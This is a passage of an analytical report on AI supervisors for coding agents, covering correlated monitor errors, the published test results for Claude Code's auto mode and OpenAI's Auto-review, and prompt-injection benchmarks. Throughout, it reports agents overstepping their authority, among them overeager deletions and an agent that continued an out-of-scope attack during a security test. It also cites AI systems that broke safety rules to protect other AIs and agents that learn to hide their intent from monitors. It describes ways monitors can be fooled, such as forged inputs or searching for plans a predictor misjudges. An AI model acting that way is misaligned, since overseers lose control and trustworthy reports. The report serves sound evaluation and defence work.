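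Results also vary with the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model were almost uncorrelated (0.12) over 62 tasks, while those of eight other models correlated at about 0.90. But when *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions, the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74. The model versions may have differed, but a buyer still could not assume that two models whose errors are independent on one kind of work would also make independent errors on another. These studies tested answers, forecasts and comparisons, not decisions to block an agent's actions, so even the most relevant figures are only a rough guide to supervision.

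The University of York's work on guardrails warns about using a model to guard the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports this warning. It asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Using a different model helps, but most of the correlation remained in this test.

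### Independence of errors, inputs and ownership

A supervisor can be independent of an agent in its errors, inputs or ownership, and it can have one kind of independence without the others. For example, a security firm may sell a supervisor that runs on the same language model as the agent and reads the same conversation, so only its ownership is independent.

Two systems miss fewer harms together when their errors are independent, but it is hard to select for independence directly. To measure it, a company needs both systems' results on examples of harmful and harmless actions whose correct verdicts are known. Choosing a very different model can also mean choosing a worse one. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models hardly correlated (0.07) with those of five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the small models were right only about two-thirds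 of the time. A vote among these five and six leading models was right in 91.5% of cases, slightly less often than the vote among GPT, Claude and Grok.

The software around a weaker supervisor may help it do better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment that varied whether a monitor read an agent's whole record at once, in sequence, or in parts whose results were combined. The way the monitor read the record made more difference than how much information it was given, and the difference was enough to let a weaker model monitor a stronger agent.

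Independent inputs can help even when the models are alike. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. If three strong models check the payment by reading the same invoice email, one convincing forgery may deceive all three. If one model instead reads the email, another the original purchase order and a third the warehouse's record of deliveries, a fraudster would have to falsify three records, two of them inside the company. The paper found that published designs rarely give monitors different evidence and usually show every monitor the agent's whole record.

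It is therefore more useful to ask which monitors can fail together than how many there are. Running them has practical drawbacks, because someone has to connect each monitor to its source and keep the records accurate, and an honest payment may be held up because a delivery note is missing.

For some harms, such as the leak from the salary file, the extra input has to be a second run of the agent with different contents in the file. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that a monitor did no better than chance when told to imagine the second run. Monitors improved when they received both a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two runs, but neither was enough alone. Running an agent twice costs about twice as much, and the second run needs a copy of the environment so that it doesn't send every email or payment again.

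A company can also make a supervisor more independent by limiting what it sees. The classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier of something false, such as that the user has already approved an action. It removes the results because hostile instructions usually arrive through them, in web pages and files. A separate probe reads those results and warns the agent about suspicious content, so a hidden instruction has to get past two checks with different inputs.

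This independence limits what the classifier can check. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Delegation causes a similar problem. When one agent gives part of its task to another, the second agent's instructions appear where the user's request would normally be, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instructions when the first agent delegates.

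When Anthropic tested other inputs, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at recognising overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the classifier had its lowest false-negative rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A supervisor has to share some input with the agent, because it can't judge whether an action was authorised without reading the request.

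The classifier, itself a Claude model, makes many of its errors when interpreting that shared input. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user, for example, had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to code), which did not authorise it to overwrite the shared history. An overeager agent misinterprets its user's request in much the same way. This is what a common-mode failure would look like, but it doesn't prove that the two models' errors are correlated, since every case in the test involved an agent exceeding its authority.

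A developer that supervises its own agent has a commercial reason to set a lenient standard or keep poor results private. An outside supervisor has less reason to protect the agent's reputation, but it wants to sell supervision, so its own error rates need checking too. The customer may also have to give the outside firm confidential records. The developer may not give the firm access to the agent's reasoning or the model's internal workings, so the best-informed supervisor is often one the developer owns.

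### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A supervisor that reads this reasoning may detect a bad intention before the agent acts on it. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that attacked a real company during a security test. The agent wrote that such an attack was outside the intended scope, but that other agents were doing the same and it should continue. Its commands alone would not have shown that it knew it was exceeding its authority.

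Anthropic regards this kind of monitoring as complementary to its own classifier. Suppose an agent edits a payment file in a way that looks routine, but writes in its reasoning that the edit will conceal an earlier mistake. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch this, while one that judges actions might not. If the agent instead deletes branches after writing that the user asked for it, the monitor that judges actions is more likely to catch the problem, because it doesn't read the excuse.

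Supervising an agent's reasoning depends on how the agent is designed. The reasoning must be legible, so the supervisor can understand it, and faithful, meaning it reflects what actually led to the action. A supervisor can't create either quality. If a model reasons in shorthand that only it can follow, or writes a respectable justification for a decision it reached some other way, even a supervisor that reads the reasoning perfectly would miss the harm.

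*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training an agent against a monitor of its reasoning teaches it to hide its intent. A developer that wants the monitor to stay useful therefore has to avoid rewarding the agent for reasoning the monitor approves of, even when such rewards would be an easy way to remove bad reasoning from view.

A new model may reason differently, so the monitor needs to be tested again whenever the model changes. The buyer also needs to know how the developer trained the agent, and only the developer can supply that evidence. This kind of supervision can't replace good design, because it relies on the developer having preserved one part of that design.

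### Who supervises the supervisor?

A supervisor can fail, and an attacker may try to influence it. IT Brew reports that Gartner wants companies to have "robust metagovernance controls" on guardian agents, which supervise other AI agents. These controls include monitoring guardian agents in real time and recording their activity in timestamped logs that nobody can alter. Gartner's analysts warn that without such controls, guardian agents could introduce their own errors, security weaknesses and regulatory breaches.

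Correlated errors limit how much adding another AI supervisor can achieve. Suppose 5% of harmful actions get past every supervisor of a certain type, and each supervisor independently misses about another 5%. One supervisor misses 10%, two together miss 5.3%, and three miss 5.01%. A hundred would still miss 5%. Common causes of failure limit a reactor's two shutdown systems in the same way, so improving the individual systems eventually makes almost no difference.

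The chain has to end in something other than another similar model. In Claude Code, for example, a fixed rule stops an agent and passes the decision to a person if the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in total. If no one is available, the software ends the session. Engineers can check this rule completely, and it doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement of how serious the situation is. But it only counts blocks, so it gives no protection when the classifier allows a harmful action.

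Unalterable logs let someone discover those misses later. Lu and Bengio suggest a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to a person or a separate control system. The monitor doesn't query the agent, change its inputs or write to any storage the agent can reach, so that the agent is less likely to detect it. It also doesn't intervene directly, so irreversible harm may already have happened by the time someone reads its report. It is better suited to measuring how often the main supervisor fails than to preventing a particular harm.

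The people who review an agent's actions are independent of language models in ways that another model is not, but they tire and can check only a small share of those actions. Their time is probably best spent on samples that include actions the supervisor allowed, because if they review only what it blocked, they will never find an action it wrongly allowed.

### A supervisor without goals

Scientist AI, the proposal that Lu and Bengio favour, instead tries to make the supervisor itself safe by design. Its Predictor, which forecasts the consequences of actions, has no goals. Besides making ordinary errors, a supervisor with its own goals might mislead the people who rely on it or side with the agent it is supposed to watch. Lu and Bengio cite research in which AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, and they suggest that models may pick up such drives by imitating human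 writing.

To prevent this, the design rewards the Predictor only for the accuracy of its predictions, not for their effects. It also uses "epistemic contextualisation", which labels statements in the training data with their source. If a company announces that its product is safe, the data records that the company said so on a certain date, but leaves open whether it is.

The same principle, applied to an agent, would turn "the user already approved this" into a record that the agent made this claim. The supervisor could then weigh the agent's explanation as evidence without accepting it as true. Anthropic gets some of the same protection by hiding explanations from its classifier, but the classifier then loses the useful information in them. If contextualisation worked reliably, a supervisor could keep that information.

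In 2026, Lu and Bengio described Scientist AI as a set of design requirements and explained where the Predictor would fit among other controls. They reported no tests of a trained Predictor, so the case for Scientist AI rests on argument so far. Bengio is also a leading proponent of the idea.

The most serious objection from the evidence on correlated errors is that a model without goals can still make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. The models in the studies by Kim, Goel and Hossain chose the same wrong answers without any motive to do so. A Predictor trained on much the same text as the agent could share its false beliefs, for example about what a software patch will do. The Predictor would then report those beliefs honestly, and the patch would still be released.

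The company would also have trouble learning how often the Predictor is wrong. If the Predictor forecasts that a patch will interrupt a service, the company won't install it and so won't see whether the forecast was right. Over time, the company would learn how often the Predictor was wrong about actions it let through, but not how often it blocked harmless ones. The company could find out by trying some blocked actions in a copy of its systems, though this works better for software than for emails to customers.

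The danger may instead come from the planning software that uses the Predictor, because that software does pursue goals. It could search through many plans until it found one whose forecast was wrong in its favour. Even a small rate of random error would then matter more than it would if plans were chosen without reference to the forecasts. If the Predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, a planner that submits 100 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk, as Claude Code's limit on repeated blocks does.

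Lu and Bengio recommend combining the Predictor with other controls that are "heterogeneous and partially independent", including conventional software and separate verifiers. They don't claim that it would be enough alone. Combining them is reasonable, since a supervisor with no incentive to deceive would remove one cause of failure that the other controls might share. How much the Predictor would add depends on how often its errors coincide with theirs, which nobody can measure until someone builds one.

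## How often do current supervisory layers stop harmful actions?

Developers of coding agents already use AI supervisors on a large scale. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second Claude model approves or blocks the agent's commands in place of the user. Anthropic now starts interactive sessions in this mode on every plan. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. Both companies have published error rates for these products. Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested auto mode on other tasks and found a false-negative rate almost five times as high as the one Anthropic had reported for real mistakes.

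### What auto mode checks

Auto mode lets an agent read and search files without review, because this changes nothing, and edit most files inside its project. Anthropic argues that checking routine edits would slow the work down, and that users can look over them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The model reviews the same material again, this time with reasoning, only if the filter would block the action. This saves time because most actions pass the filter. The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions.

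The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block, including actions that destroy data, weaken security or affect other people's work. An action that breaks one of these rules may still go ahead if the user authorised it, but anything the agent decides for itself counts as unauthorised.

The version that Anthropic described in March 2026 based these decisions only on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic has since made Claude Code check some facts itself and pass them to the classifier, so that the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them. For example, before a command that could discard work not yet saved in version control, Claude Code checks whether there is any such work.

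After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. Repeated blocks still bring in the user. In March, they also ended unattended runs, but according to the current manual, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action.

### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions:

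| Actions tested | Number | Error rate of the fast filter alone | Error rate of both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removed about 810 of the filter's 850 false alarms, but it more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. Anthropic accepted this because a tool that wrongly blocked one action in 12 would interrupt the work constantly.

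The 17% miss rate is the most informative of these figures because it comes from dangerous actions that agents really attempted, but it rests on only about nine misses. It is compatible with any true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. If the true rate were 9%, a test of this size would produce nine or more misses about 4% of the time. If it were 30%, the test would produce nine or fewer about 3% of the time. The range for the invented leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%.

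The true miss rate for overeager actions may also be above 17%, for two reasons. First, Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the classifier to catch too. Second, Anthropic used the same set to tune the fast filter, and developers usually get better results on cases they have tuned for than on new ones.

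In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent, as with "clean up the PR". Sometimes it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These consent errors may help explain why the classifier did better on leaks. Users rarely intend to send credentials to an unknown address, so detecting the danger is usually enough.

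To lift a block under the current Anthropic manual, a user must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. An approval normally covers one action. These rules directly address the typical miss, but a model still has to apply them, and only a new test on real cases could show how reliably it does.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

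In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and people. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were taking part in a coding study. Once per session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

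Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the human testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, as one would expect if the testers and auto mode tend to make errors on the same commands.

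This is strong evidence that auto mode is better than hurried approval. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain why they refused so few, since even the early rate was low.

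The study doesn't measure careful review. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve before it starts work. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at hundreds of small ones. An engineer who examines each change to a bank's live systems might catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

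The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm, which is an environmental limit.

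Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions but 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have a slightly higher rate of serious harm, 0.72 cases per 1,000 sessions compared with 0.63. People who keep manual approval may also do riskier work. The controlled study is better evidence because it tested both on the same commands.

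### Before and after an outside attack

The British company Apollo Research spent two weeks testing auto mode with simulated attacks. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested again, including with attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

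Part of that improvement could come from fitting the classifier to attacks Anthropic already knew, so the results on held-out attacks are more informative. Among these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss about 8% (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the gain therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks of the same general kind. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

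### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex normally confines its agent to a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. The agent must ask for approval to do anything else. With Auto-review, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reasons for separating the two roles. The main agent has a task to finish and may treat approval as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

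According to OpenAI's manual, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. Because it receives the results, it could check whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up, which auto mode's classifier couldn't do in March. But hostile text in those results can also reach the reviewer.

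If the reviewer denies a request, the agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

In an example that Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, and OpenAI estimates that interruptions usually fall by a factor of roughly 200.

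These figures measure convenience. A reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone and would have an approval rate of 100%. If 5 of the 720 requests were harmful, a reviewer that denied those 5 and 2 harmless ones would have the same 99% approval rate as a reviewer that denied 7 harmless requests and approved all 5 harmful ones.

OpenAI reported that its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This rate measures how often the reviewer agrees with users, which is a poor standard if those users approve requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did.

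The evidence on safety comes from separate tests, mostly on invented cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories, but only 90.2% once Trębacz and colleagues added other categories, including data deletion and tampering. They explain that the cases it allowed were mostly ones it did not judge serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with it. They may be right, but a team that waits until after a test to decide which misses matter can excuse too many. Grading the severity of each case before the test would avoid this problem.

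In another test, the reviewer scored 96.1% for detecting harmful runs. A run counted as detected if the reviewer would have denied at least one action in it, which is easier than denying the harmful one. A reviewer that denied 1% of actions at random would count as detecting about 39% of runs with 50 reviewed actions. The denial might also come after the damage. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases in these tests, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

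Auto-review's 9.7% and auto mode's 17% don't show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI invented its overeager cases, Anthropic took its cases from real sessions, and nobody knows which set is harder. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers could mislead the reviewer in some cases and that the agent's actions inside the sandbox never reach it. They don't present Auto-review as a guarantee.

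### From 17% to 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. The requests covered four kinds of work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Within each kind, the requests varied in how explicit they were (four levels), how many items they seemed to cover (four levels) and whether the systems involved were low-risk or high-risk.

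A user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster with similarly named jobs that the agent had to leave alone. A fixed rule determined which jobs the request covered. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81%, 95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

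Some of the misses were file edits that auto mode doesn't review:

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Edits that skip review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The classifier reviews 64% of unsafe actions and misses 70% of those. The overall miss rate is therefore 81%, because 36% of unsafe actions are never reviewed and another 45% are reviewed but missed. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the unsafe actions it reviewed, the overall rate would still have been 47%, and with a perfect classifier it would have been 36%.

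The unreviewed edits partly reflect how the researchers built the test. Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 occurred in the task of deleting stored files, where a project file stood in for cloud storage and editing it counted as deleting something. To delete files from real cloud storage, the agent would normally need a command that the classifier reviews. But some projects contain files that control live systems, such as server settings, and for those files the lack of review could be as serious as in the test.

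Most of the difference from Anthropic's 17% remains even without these edits, most likely because of how the cases were chosen. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the wrong command could look almost identical to the right one. To tell them apart, the classifier often needed to know who owned a job or a branch, but it couldn't see the tool results containing that information. In the branch task, where all the actions were Git commands, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions. Anthropic itself gives "Clean up old branches" as an example of a request where auto mode should block the deletion.

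The classifier was also stricter on high-risk systems than on low-risk ones, but not much better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. From low-risk to high-risk systems, its false-negative rate fell from 88% to 75%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. Overall, the agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. Each request ran only once in each condition, so this difference could be due to chance.

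The 81% miss rate also calls for caution. The tools were simulated, and a Claude model judged whether each action was safe. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would put about 30 labels in doubt. Since the test, Anthropic has also replaced the classifier's default model and given it more information.

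Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests measure different kinds of work. A company whose staff give precise instructions in a tidy project has reason to expect a miss rate closer to 17%. The rate could be much higher where many people share a cluster and give vague instructions.

A study may also test something other than the product it names. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs auto mode's rules with gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Any error rates from this test apply to that combination, not to auto mode as Anthropic normally supplies it.

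### The same action, with and without permission

If supervisors mostly fail by misreading consent, a good test should vary the consent and keep the action the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 50 scenarios, each of which places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The agent has permission in two of them, perhaps because a manager has delegated the authority to it, and lacks permission in the other two, perhaps because the manager has withdrawn that authority. A supervisor that has only learned that refunds are risky will get half of the contexts wrong.

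Three security experts labelled the contexts independently and agreed on 186 of the 200. Jing and colleagues tested eight guardrails on 160 contexts, half permitted and half forbidden. The two that made no mistakes were Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model that worked from a written policy, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model made for applying policies. Three others approved between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones. Qwen3Guard, a filter trained to recognise harmful content, approved every permitted operation but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A forbidden refund contains no offensive or dangerous text, so a content filter has little to detect.

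A perfect score on 80 forbidden operations puts the upper bound on the false-negative rate at about 4%, or about 7% if contexts from the same scenario always succeed or fail together. Such a score is weak evidence of performance on other material, as a second set of cases showed. This set contained 1,215 requests from published examples of access-control rules, and software that applies the rules supplied the correct answers. Safeguard wrongly approved 12 of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted ones. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten.

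Jing and colleagues also found that a system can block an action without the model having refused it. They had the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B write a structured explanation with each verdict. In one run, the system blocked all 80 forbidden operations, an apparent false-negative rate of zero. But only 22 of those blocks were real refusals. In the other 58 cases, the software couldn't read the format of the model's answer and blocked the action by default. Just 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. When the researchers forced the model to use a readable format, it still blocked all 80 forbidden operations and let 71 permitted ones through.

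Adding a second supervisor, like using a strict one, can block too many permitted requests to be worthwhile. On the access-control set, Safeguard caught the one request that Qwen3.5-27B had wrongly approved, but requiring Safeguard's approval as well would have blocked another 171 permitted requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the wrong approval would be and how often forbidden requests occur.

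These tests cover single decisions by openly available models, not complete products working through a long session. Jing and colleagues also used AI to help draft the scenarios. Their design is still the more useful contribution, because an evaluator could apply it to auto mode or Auto-review. The branch case would need only two versions, one where the user asks the agent to delete a named branch from the server and one where the user asks for a general clean-up.

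### What a sound evaluation reports

A false-negative rate means little without a description of the test behind it. The main published results differ on almost every point that a buyer would need to know:

| | Auto mode, tested by Anthropic (March 2026) | Auto-review, tested by OpenAI (April 2026) | Auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harmful cases | Real overeager actions and invented leaks | Mostly invented | Agent's actions on deliberately ambiguous requests |
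| Number of harmful cases | 52 real, 1,000 invented | Not given | 142 |
| Actions that skip review | Not reported separately | Left out of the main miss rates | Included and reported separately |
| False negatives | 17% real, 5.7% invented | 9.7% for overeager actions | 81% |
| False positives | 0.4% | Denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 20% |
| Held-out cases | Not for the 52, which Anthropic used for tuning | Not stated | Yes, since Anthropic had no part in the test |
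| Baseline | None tested | Manual approval, for interruptions only | The same agent without auto mode |

An evaluation should report real and invented cases separately because they serve different purposes. Real cases show what agents actually attempt, but the set can include only those that someone noticed. Invented cases can cover rare and severe harms in large numbers, though their difficulty depends on who writes them.

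The precision of a measured miss rate depends on the number of harmful actions tested. To measure a rate near 17% to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 220 independent harmful actions, four times as many as Anthropic had.

A buyer should measure coverage from its own records by counting how many of its agents' actions skip review, then checking which of those could do harm. Almost none may be harmful if the agents edit a website's text, but if they edit files that configure live servers, unreviewed edits may be the greatest danger, however accurate the classifier is.

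Both error rates should also come from closely matched cases. Anthropic's 0.4% and 17% come from different sets, so they don't show how well the classifier separates a permitted deletion from a forbidden one that looks like it. Both rates were far higher on the ambiguous requests, where permitted and forbidden actions were similar. An evaluation should count unreadable answers and failed reviews separately from refusals, because repairing the software may fix them without changing the supervisor's judgement.

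Developers will and should keep adjusting their supervisors to the failures they know about. Someone else therefore has to withhold a set of test cases from the developers and rerun them after each important change to the classifier, its instructions or the agent. Apollo's second test did this for one set of attacks.

A supervisor should be compared with whatever check would be in place without it. A developer who turns off all permission prompts would have no check, and many others would have the kind of hurried approval that stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. A bank that has two engineers examine every change to its payment system should test the supervisor against those engineers on the same changes, giving the engineers their usual amount of time.

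## Does changing the agent or adding a supervisor reduce harm more?

A company can reduce harmful actions by putting a supervisor over its agent or by switching to a more careful agent. The supervisor's detection rate alone can't show which would help more, because it doesn't measure how many harmful actions each agent would attempt. A supervisor that catches 90% of harmful actions cuts harm tenfold, as would switching to an agent that attempts a tenth as many.

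Suppose a careless agent attempts 100 harmful actions in every 10,000 and a careful one attempts 10. If a supervisor misses 17% of the careless agent's attempts, 17 get through, which is more than the 10 the careful agent would cause without a supervisor. Supervising the careful agent would cut its harms to 1.7 at the same miss rate, but only to 6 if its subtler mistakes raised the miss rate to 60%. Measuring these effects requires a factorial design, in which both agents do the same tasks with and without the supervisor. The experiment should count completed harms rather than blocked attempts, because a blocked agent may find a safer way, give up or try again.

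### Four combinations tested on prompt injection

In July 2026, a firm called Trajectory Labs ran a test of this kind for Anthropic. It wrote 72 scenarios in which the agent meets hidden instructions while doing a task, and ran each scenario ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The test covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and three Claude models in Claude Code, with and without each company's own reviewer:

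| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With the company's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Latest Claude models | 0.09% (2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |

Anthropic published the percentages, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit them if each model had 720 runs.

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, cut successful attacks about threefold. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the Claude models. Even with Auto-review, they succeeded about 60 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against the Claude models without a reviewer. On these figures, changing the agent reduced successful attacks far more than adding a supervisor did.

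The test can't show whether Anthropic's reviewer, auto mode, is better than OpenAI's, auto-review, because auto mode had only about two attacks to stop, while auto-review had well over 100. Even if auto mode had no effect, 2,160 runs would produce no successful attacks about 14% of the time. A fair comparison would have each reviewer supervise the same agent.

### What the 200-fold difference includes

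Two successes are too few to measure a rate precisely. If the runs are independent, the 95% range for the unsupervised Claude models is about 0.01% to 0.33%, so the difference between the agents could be anywhere from 57-fold to 1,700-fold.

The runs may not be independent either, in which case the upper bound for a Claude model with no successes in 720 runs could be as high as 4% instead of 0.4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in its test of agents that operate a computer through the screen, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously. But even if the unsupervised Claude models had a true rate of 4%, GPT-5.6 Sol's would be nearly five times as high. The evidence therefore seems to support the ranking of the two agents more strongly than the size of the gap between them.

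The comparison also changed more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran in Claude Code at a lower one. The surrounding software can matter a great deal. In *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of a set of coding tasks in Codex but 34.5% of the same tasks in Grok Build. That study measured task success, not resistance to attack, but a buyer can't assume that the model alone explains the 200-fold difference.

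The reviewer may not account for all of the threefold reduction. The unsupervised runs used Codex's Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so some of the reduction may come from an environmental limit.

The attacks could have biased the results for or against the newer Claude models, because Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. Attacks that work on one Claude model may work better on its successors than on a rival's model, which would make the newer Claude models look worse than they are. But Anthropic may also have trained those models against weaknesses it found in Opus 4.7, which would make them look better. Optimising attacks against each model in turn would remove this doubt.

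Anthropic funded and published the study, so it had a commercial interest in the result and could choose what to report. However, it kept the scenarios hidden from its own developers and disclosed two facts that help OpenAI's case. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review in the week before publication, which could change the results. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks. Anthropic does not report how many of the users' tasks the agents finished, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have had a perfect score.

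Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a researcher claimed to have found an attack that usually succeeds against auto mode. The zero in the table therefore applies only to 72 scenarios, not to prompt injection in general. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) says he thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

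A second benchmark suggests a smaller gap between the agents. The security firm Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers, and chose 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, about a 15-fold difference. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. These figures also come from Anthropic's system card, but more organizations helped build this benchmark than the first. The Claude models had no extra safeguards in this test, while the other companies' models may have had some.

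### Upgrading the model or adding a probe

Comparing versions of one company's model avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's system card reports how often attacks succeeded against four Claude models in coding work, with and without a probe that inspects what tools return and flags suspected injections. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, the results were:

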